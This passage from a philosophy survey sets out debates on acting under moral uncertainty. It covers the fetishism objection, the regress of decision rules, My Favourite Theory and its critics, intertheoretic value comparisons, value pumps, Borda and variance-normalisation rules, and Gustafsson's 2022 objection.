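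Tarsney adds that Smith's argument does not fit well with Weatherson's view. Smith assumes that good people's motives change with their moral beliefs, so that a utilitarian who becomes a Kantian starts to care about keeping promises for its own sake. Weatherson has to deny this, because he thinks good people care about what in fact matters, whatever they believe. Tarsney prefers James Dreier's idea that good people want to become people who care about the right things. If such a person began to suspect that animal suffering matters, they would try to care about it more, and might then avoid meat for the animals' sake.

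MacAskill and colleagues think people should care both about doing right and about the things that make acts right. To show that concern for rightness is not always a vice, they imagine someone choosing between two buttons with no idea what either does. On one moral theory pressing either button is right, and on another only pressing the first is. A conscientious person would press the first. But Weatherson could treat this like the original version of Frank's case. The person choosing lacks ordinary facts about what the buttons do, so the example does not show that purely moral doubts matter.

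A better example appears in one of their footnotes. Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought much more about whether animals matter as much as humans. Suppose she will forget the episode afterwards, so the letter could improve only this decision. It seems obvious that she should buy it, even though on either moral view it would be slightly better to save the money and give the whole vial to the patient it favours. Weatherson agrees that moral reflection is good, and says that when people reflect they are trying to organise and reconcile their values. This explains what Susan would be doing when she read the letter, but not why her uncertainty makes it worth paying for, which Sepielli argues is what Weatherson needs to explain.

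### From a bad motive to a false rule

Even if moral caution did require a bad motive, it would not follow that people should not be cautious. Sepielli thinks Weatherson's comparison with Bruce works only if there is a link between the two, and he considers two ways of making it. One is to say that the bad motive makes the act wrong. But we do not normally tell people to avoid an otherwise good act because they would do it for a bad reason, and someone who rejected a rule to keep their motives pure would be more of a fetishist than Martha.

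The other is to treat the bad motive as evidence against the rule. Sepielli replies that this makes sense only if people who did not follow the rule would have better motives. If Martha knows she has doubts and ignores them, she is taking what he calls a leap of faith, and it is hard to see why that would be more admirable.

In *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, Hicks says the objection could mean that acting from a fetishistic motive is impermissible, that it is vicious, or that the resulting act has no moral worth, meaning that the person deserves no praise for it. She concentrates on the third version, which assumes that people deserve praise only when they respond to the reasons that make their act right. Hicks accepts this assumption for the sake of argument, but thinks a plausible theory of the reasons people have in non-ideal conditions would count some moral caution as a proper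 response to them. She also notes that refusing to be cautious because one's act would lack moral worth seems a little fetishistic itself.

Sepielli is right that a bad motive does not generally show that a rule is false. But the Oxford theory is more vulnerable than most because MacAskill and colleagues explain "appropriate" in terms of what a conscientious person would prefer, and such a person cares about doing right as such. If this concern were a vice, it would be unclear why anyone should want to act as that person would. It could still be rational for people who have the concern to follow the theory. MacAskill and colleagues make this point too, noting that even someone with immoral aims can pursue them rationally. The fetishism objection could therefore undermine the claim that moral caution is a virtue, but not the claim that it is rational for people who want to do right.

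### Doubts about the rules themselves

People who want to be cautious still need a rule for how to do it, and they can doubt any such rule. They may then need another rule for choosing between rules, and may doubt that one too. Weatherson illustrates this with a woman who divides her credence between three moral theories, X, Y and Z. In the table, 0 means an option is permissible and a negative number shows how wrong it is.

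| Option | X (credence 0.5) | Y (credence 0.1) | Z (credence 0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

For example, the expected value of D is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −1. (Weatherson's paper gives −2, a slip that does not affect the ranking.) A fourth option, A, is the right one, but the woman thinks it would be horrible.

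Lockhart would advise her to do what is most likely to be permissible, which is B. Sepielli would advise her to maximise expected moral value by choosing D. She cannot tell which of them is right, so she avoids any option that either rule ranks last among these three. That excludes D and B, so she chooses C, which neither of them would recommend.

Weatherson uses the example to answer the complaint that "do the right thing, whatever it is" does not help someone who does not know what is right. He thinks rules for moral uncertainty have the same problem. If Sepielli's rule is correct, the woman should have chosen D, even though she considered his rule and sincerely declined to follow it. Any theorist has to judge some people by a standard they do not accept. Weatherson thinks it is better for that standard to be about what is really valuable than about the technicalities of moral uncertainty.

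### Ways of stopping the regress

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone faces an infinite regress in practice. A person might be uncertain at any given level, but it does not follow that she could be uncertain at every level at once. They find it hard even to say what uncertainty at the fourth level would mean. They suggest that people should follow the correct rule at the first level where they are not uncertain, and that people are not uncertain about rules they have never considered. But they leave the content of the higher rules open, so they do not say how Weatherson's character should choose between Lockhart and Sepielli. They also accept Weatherson's main point. Even the rule "deal with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit" applies to people who do not believe it.

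Sepielli has suggested several other solutions. In *Should You Look Before You Leap*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he distinguishes background doubts from the conscious feeling of not knowing what to do. He is not completely certain what the strings on a guitar are, but he can play a chord without thinking, whereas on the banjo he has to try. Similarly, people may stop feeling uncertain after considering a few levels of rules, and then they can act. Tarsney objects that ignoring the chance of a mistake doesn't become reasonable just because someone no longer feels uncertain. Sepielli largely agrees, but thinks it is still better to take a leap of faith about a higher rule than about morality itself.

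Sepielli (2014), in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do…*, describes a man called Solomon, who thinks a murderer probably deserves jail but is not sure. Someone who has written a book on moral uncertainty advises Solomon to free the murderer, because wrongly jailing him would be worse than wrongly freeing him. Solomon jails him anyway. If Solomon has a different view of how to handle uncertainty, his choice may be irrational given his doubts about punishment but rational given that view. Sepielli therefore distinguishes several orders of rationality. He hopes to show that each higher order will rule out some of a person's options and never bring one back. But, as Tarsney points out, several options might survive at every level, and people could also disagree about how to choose among those.

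The regress would be harmless if the scores given by the rules gradually converged. Suppose the rules someone takes seriously give one option scores from −8 to 0 and another option scores from −3 to −1. At the next level, all the rules she takes seriously give scores in the middle half of each range. The ranges shrink to −6 to −2 and −2.5 to −1.5, and at the level after that to −5 to −3 and −2.25 to −1.75. The second option is now ahead on every rule, and will stay ahead if the ranges keep narrowing in this way, so she can stop and choose it.

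This works only if the rules score options on a common scale, but Lockhart's rule uses the probability that an option is permissible, while Sepielli's uses amounts of moral value. The ranges also have to keep shrinking enough for one option to come out ahead, which may not happen if the person gives any credence to rules that allow no compromise. Tarsney sees no reason to expect that everyone will eventually reach a level where the rules they find credible agree.

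Tarsney's own solution is to accept that one principle, the enkratic principle, applies to people whatever they believe about it. Roughly, it requires people to respond coherently to their reasons as they see them. People should then be guided by all their beliefs about what to do except their beliefs about this principle. Tarsney thinks this exception, which may seem odd, is justified because following the principle is simply what being rational means. If someone is certain that an option is best, it is hard to see how choosing anything else could be a coherent response. People can reject utilitarianism, by contrast, without being irrational. Any further doubts are about how to work out what the enkratic principle requires, and people can stop when more thought isn't worth the effort.

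Tarsney thus agrees with Weatherson that some standard applies even to people who reject it, but denies that it has to be the true morality. He leaves open how to formulate the enkratic principle. If it requires people to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the woman in Weatherson's example should choose D, and is mistaken to choose C however sincerely she made up her own rule. Her mistake, on Tarsney's view, would be failing to respond coherently to her own moral doubts, whereas Weatherson thinks it is failing to choose A.

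## Gustafsson and Torpman's case for following the most credible theory

Gustafsson and Torpman's rule, in its simplest form, lets people do whatever their most credible moral theory permits. Lockhart named it My Favourite Theory. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) notes that many people already seem to handle their moral doubts this way. They call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to do what their theory requires. In the same paper, however, he rejects the rule he used to defend, and gives one of the strongest arguments against it.

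### The Different Stakes objection

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.51 in one theory and 0.49 in another. Her two options have the following values:

| | Theory 1 (credence 0.51) | Theory 2 (credence 0.49) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky option | 5 | 1 | 3.04 |
| Safe option | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she should take the risky option, because theory 1 is slightly more credible. But the risky option is only one unit better on theory 1 and three units worse on theory 2. According to the Different Stakes objection, the rule is wrong because it doesn't account for this difference. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of someone who could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. If she thinks it only slightly more likely than not that harming people is no worse than failing to help them, going ahead seems reckless. Under the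 rule, Susan also may not split the drug between her two patients, since doing so is wrong on both of the views she takes seriously.

Gustafsson and Torpman reply that the objection depends on an intertheoretic comparison, namely that three units on theory 2 are more than one unit on theory 1. But moral theories don't normally specify how to convert their units into those of other theories. Gustafsson compares them to currencies. We can trade two currencies without a universal currency, but we need an exchange rate, and he thinks any rate between moral theories would be arbitrary.

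Total and average utilitarianism illustrate the difficulty. If a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness, average utilitarianism hardly ever affects the result. Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. At this exchange rate, someone should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a theory should have more influence when more is at stake on it. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This risk would have dominated any calculation of whether to go ahead, but that was no reason to treat the end of the world as less bad. The reply is fair, but it helps only if we already know how much is at stake on each theory.

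### Looking for an exchange rate

Jacob Ross and Sepielli suggested looking for common ground. If two theories agree about how much better one option is than another, we can use that difference as a shared unit. Gustafsson and Torpman show that this can lead to a contradiction when someone takes three theories seriously. Let u1, u2 and u3 be the sizes of one unit of value on the three theories. Suppose theories 1 and 3 agree about a difference that comes to two units on theory 1 and one unit on theory 3, so that u3 = 2u1. Similar agreements between the other pairs might give u1 = 2u2 and u2 = 2u3. It follows that

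u3 = 2u1 = 4u2 = 8u3

Only zero equals eight times itself, so u3 must be zero, and so must u1 and u2. Nothing would then matter on any of the theories.

MacAskill and colleagues find that even with only two theories, the exchange rate between them can vary from case to case. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Suppose a life's value is its length under utilitarianism and the square root of its length under a version of prioritarianism. Both theories agree that giving nine more years to each of two similar people is twice as good as giving them to one. But for people who have lived 16 years, the benefit to each is 9 units under utilitarianism and 1 under prioritarianism, while for people who have lived 64 years, it is 9 under utilitarianism and about 0.54 under prioritarianism. The exchange rate is therefore 9 to 1 for the younger people and more than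 16 to 1 for the older people.

Sepielli also suggested comparing theories by how strongly a person would blame someone for an act if each theory were true, a method the 2014 paper also criticises. MacAskill and colleagues object that a person may not be inclined to blame others much, and that this has no bearing on how wrong an act is. Lockhart's method is to treat the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Sepielli considers this arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. Lockhart's method also gives odd results when two theories differ only about animals. Suppose a world with 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories, and adding 800 animals raises this to 500 on one of them. Making the best world equally good on both theories would cut the value of the humans from 100 to 20 on the theory that values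 animals, even though the theories agree about humans.

The Oxford authors therefore reject all of these methods, but they still think comparisons are often possible. We understand the claim that killing animals is much worse if they have rights like ours than if they don't, and the claim that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination. MacAskill and colleagues explain such comparisons by supposing that choiceworthiness is a real quantity like mass, with one scale for all theories. Just as everything could have had twice its actual mass, two theories could rank all options in the same way while much more is at stake according to one of them. Suppose Sophie used to value her family's welfare more than that of strangers, and now thinks everyone's welfare matters equally. She could believe that her family matters less than she had thought, or she could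 believe that strangers matter more, in which case the stakes are higher in general.

Gustafsson replies that a universal scale moves the problem to how people divide their credence. There would be many versions of utilitarianism that differ only in how much is at stake, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to prefer one of them, so any division of credence between them would be arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues think we have some intuitions about which versions of a theory to accept. For example, it would be absurd to accept a version of prioritarianism on which an extra year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism. Such intuitions rule out extreme exchange rates, but they don't help us choose between a version on which the year is worth the same as on utilitarianism and one on which it is worth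 twice as much. In a close case, that choice could change what a person should do.

More recently, Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, tries to avoid comparing the theories directly by asking how much a person would want each option if a given theory were true. Since the answers all concern one person's desires, they can share a scale. But these desires reflect self-interest as well as moral commitment. Under this proposal, someone who would care little about animals even if they mattered a great deal morally would have little reason to be cautious about eating them. The proposal is therefore a theory of what is rational for a person with those desires, and it may not satisfy people who want to know how to avoid serious wrongdoing.

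### The value pump

Another way to avoid comparisons is to do whatever is most likely to be right, which Gustafsson and Torpman call My Favourite Option. It often agrees with My Favourite Theory but can differ from it when several less credible theories favour the same act. Gustafsson and Torpman reject it because it is vulnerable to a value pump, a series of choices in which following the rule each time leads to an outcome that is worse on every theory than another the person could have had.

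Suppose someone finds three theories equally credible, and they rank three options as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | a3 | a2 | a1 |
| Theory 2 | a2 | a1 | a3 |
| Theory 3 | a1 | a3 | a2 |

She starts with a1 and can switch to a2. Theories 1 and 2 rank a2 above a1, so switching has a two-thirds chance of being right, and she switches. She can then switch to a3, which theories 1 and 3 rank above a2, so she does. Finally, she can switch to a version of a1 that is only slightly worse than the original, so that theories 2 and 3 still rank it above a3. She takes it, although she could have kept the original a1, which is better on all three theories. Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who discovered that majorities can prefer candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A.

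A person who always follows the same theory makes consistent choices over time, provided the theory itself ranks options consistently. For Gustafsson and Torpman, the main attraction of My Favourite Theory is that it seemed to offer this consistency without requiring any way to compare value across theories.

### Ties, past choices and dominance

The simple version of the rule needs some changes. MacAskill and colleagues describe John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday under the pro-life view and punish himself for it on Thursday under the pro-choice view. Gustafsson and Torpman's final version therefore lets a person follow one of several theories tied for most credible only if she has not violated it more recently than the others. John violated the pro-choice view by sabotaging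 the clinic, so he can't then use that view to justify punishing himself.

This also stops the value pump. Someone who moves from a1 to a2 and then to a3 has followed theory 1 both times but violated theory 3 and then theory 2. She must now follow theory 1, which ranks a3 above the worsened a1, so she stays with a3.

The simple version also gives bad advice when a person's favourite theory permits two options and a less credible theory forbids one of them. She has nothing to lose by avoiding the forbidden option, but the rule lets her choose it. In the final version, she has to consult her second-favourite theory in such cases, then her third if the second also permits both, and so on.

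MacAskill and colleagues point out that these changes make the rule less simple. They also object that the rule gives up the comparison with ordinary risk, which was the main reason to think moral doubts matter, and so has little advantage over Harman's and Weatherson's view. My Favourite Theory doesn't escape the regress of rules either, since people can doubt it too.

### What counts as one theory

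Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in a deontological theory, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and 0.6 in consequentialism. My Favourite Theory requires her to follow consequentialism. She then learns that there are two slightly different versions of consequentialism and gives each a credence of 0.3. The deontological theory is now the one she finds most credible, so she may be required to let ten people die, where before she was required to kill one person to save them. Yet her credence that she should kill is still 0.6, since both versions of consequentialism require it.

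Gustafsson and Torpman respond with a principle for counting theories. Two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. One of their examples involves a hundred versions of Kantianism. Suppose, for illustration, that she has a credence of 0.0098 in each and the remaining 0.02 in a rival theory. If she is certain that the Kantian theories will never differ on a choice she faces, they count as one theory with a credence of 0.98, and she follows it. If she thinks two of them might differ one day, those two count as separate. If this is true of every pair, she has to follow the rival.

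MacAskill uses a similar case against the principle. Tracy has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ slightly in how much weight they give to the worse off. She can produce a larger total benefit that is distributed unequally, or a slightly smaller one that is distributed equally. All the prioritarian theories favour the equal distribution here, but they count as separate theories because they disagree in a few rare cases. My Favourite Theory therefore requires her to follow utilitarianism and choose the larger total, even though she is 98% sure that this choice is wrong.

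Gustafsson answers with a dilemma. If the objection is that Tracy should do what is probably right, it relies on My Favourite Option and leads to value pumps. If the objection is that the prioritarian theories belong together, there must be a good way of grouping theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can use it too. It would not help to say only that Tracy should avoid what is almost certainly wrong, because cycles can still arise, as they can in elections that require a very large majority. With fifty theories and fifty options arranged in the same kind of circle as before, each step would have a 98% chance of being right, and the last step could still leave her with a worse version of what she started with. Gustafsson also suggests that a theory may deserve less influence if it needs an arbitrary choice of weights.

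The dilemma shows that Tracy's case can't support a simple rule about probabilities, but it doesn't make the advice to Tracy any easier to accept. The prioritarian theories seem to belong together in this choice because they agree about it, and they may not in another. MacAskill and colleagues also say that their objection doesn't depend on a principle against doing what is almost certainly wrong. They can't accept such a principle, since their own rule sometimes recommends an option that is certainly wrong, as it does for Susan.

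Tarsney proposed a version of the rule that first combines all the theories whose stakes a person can compare, and then follows the most credible group. This helps if she can compare the versions of prioritarianism with one another. MacAskill and colleagues note that if she can't, she still has to follow utilitarianism.

### The Oxford alternatives

The Oxford authors have their own rules for cases without comparisons between theories. When theories only rank options, the authors use the Borda rule, named after an eighteenth-century voting method. In its simplest form, an option gets one point on a theory for each option that the theory ranks below it. One then multiplies each theory's points by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results.

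MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the rule with Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She could convict him, acquit him, or order a retrial, which would make a riot much less likely.

| | Utilitarianism (0.35) | Common-sense morality (0.34) | Deontology (0.31) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
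| Retrial | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Acquit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.96 |

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both imply that Julia should convict. The Borda rule implies that she should order a retrial, which is at least second best on every theory. That verdict seems much more sensible, and reaching it doesn't require her to compare how much is at stake on the different theories.

Some theories also show how far apart options are, but in units we can't compare with those of other theories. The Borda rule would ignore these distances, so the Oxford authors use variance normalisation instead. Variance measures how widely a theory's scores are spread around their average. The method rescales each theory so that its scores have the same variance, then maximises the expected value of the rescaled scores. Suppose two equally credible theories score three options at 10, 9 and 0, and at 0, 90 and 100.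 The Borda rule gives all three options the same total. After rescaling, the scores are about 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41 on the first theory and −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82 on the second. The method chooses the second option because it is nearly the best on both theories. The rescaling is meant to give equally credible theories equal influence, without claiming that their units are the same size.

These rules are also vulnerable to value pumps. With only two options, each rule favours the one more likely to be better, so a person offered one switch at a time would go round the same circle as before. MacAskill and colleagues accept that adding or removing an option can change which of the others is appropriate, but they doubt that value pumps are a serious problem. They cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that people with circular preferences need not be open to exploitation. They add that whether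 someone ends up with a worse outcome may depend on whether she should look ahead. Gustafsson thinks that even a minimal requirement to reason backwards from later choices defeats Ahmed's argument.

### Gustafsson's second thoughts

In 2022 Gustafsson found a different problem, which affects My Favourite Theory as well as its rivals. Suppose someone finds two theories equally credible. She is about to read a paper with a new argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which. The paper will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 0.6. She will then face a choice that depends on what she has learned.

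| | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the argument supports theory 1 | Risky | 5 | 1 |
| | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| If the argument supports theory 2 | Risky | 1 | 5 |
| | Safe | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory tells her to take the risky option either way, since the theory she has come to favour always ranks it first. Before she reads the paper, the chance that its argument will support theory 1, if theory 1 is true, is (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. On theory 1, following the rule therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the safe option has a value of 4. The same is true on theory 2, so she can be sure in advance that following the rule has a worse expected value than always taking the safe option, whichever theory is correct.

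This is a stronger objection than Different Stakes because it doesn't require comparing one theory's units with the other's. It only requires comparing 3.4 with 4 on theory 1, and again on theory 2. The Borda rule and variance normalisation fail in the same way. Each choice has only two options, so both rules ignore that the less credible theory has three units at stake and the more credible one has only one. They favour the risky option because its probability of being better is 0.6. Gustafsson thinks any plausible rule that avoids intertheoretic comparisons will do the same. Without such comparisons, all one can say about each choice is that the theories disagree and that one is more credible.

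It may seem odd for the stakes to depend on which theory the argument supports, so Gustafsson gives a more complicated example in which a separate chance event determines them. With the same change in credence, following My Favourite Theory has an expected value of 5.3 according to each theory, while always playing safe has a value of 6.

Someone could avoid the problem by making a plan before reading the paper and sticking to it. Neither theory would permit the plan of always taking the risky option. Gustafsson objects that she would be ignoring new moral evidence, and that there is no reason a plan made at one particular time should bind her later.

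Another response is to rescale each theory using all possible options, not just those available now. This would keep the exchange rate fixed, but some theories set no limit to how good or bad an option can be, so their variance may be undefined. MacAskill and colleagues address this by giving different possible options different weights. Gustafsson finds the weights ad hoc, and thinks it implausible that they should depend on what the person believed before she had any evidence. The objection still applies directly to the version that MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer, which uses only the available options. They prefer it partly because nobody could work out where an option ranks among all possible ones.

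Maximising expected value avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate between the theories stays the same. Let one unit on theory 2 be worth k units on theory 1. The risky option has the higher expected value after an argument for theory 1 only if k is less than 0.5, and after an argument for theory 2 only if k is more than 2. If k is fixed, the risky option therefore cannot have the higher expected value both times.

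Gustafsson still thinks that any choice of k is arbitrary, but he concludes that maximising expected value might be the best approach, because even an arbitrary exchange rate makes a person's choices consistent with one another. He also leaves open the possibility that it is irrational to be uncertain between moral theories at all. As he admits, this is not much help to someone who is uncertain, since it doesn't tell her which theory to be certain of.

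An arbitrary exchange rate is easier to accept when the exact figure doesn't matter. In this example, the safe option is favoured both times for any value of k between 0.5 and 2, so the person needs only a rough idea of how the theories compare. If she can't say whether k is closer to 0.1 or 10, the rule's advice will be consistent once she picks a figure, but her choice of figure determines which theory she follows.
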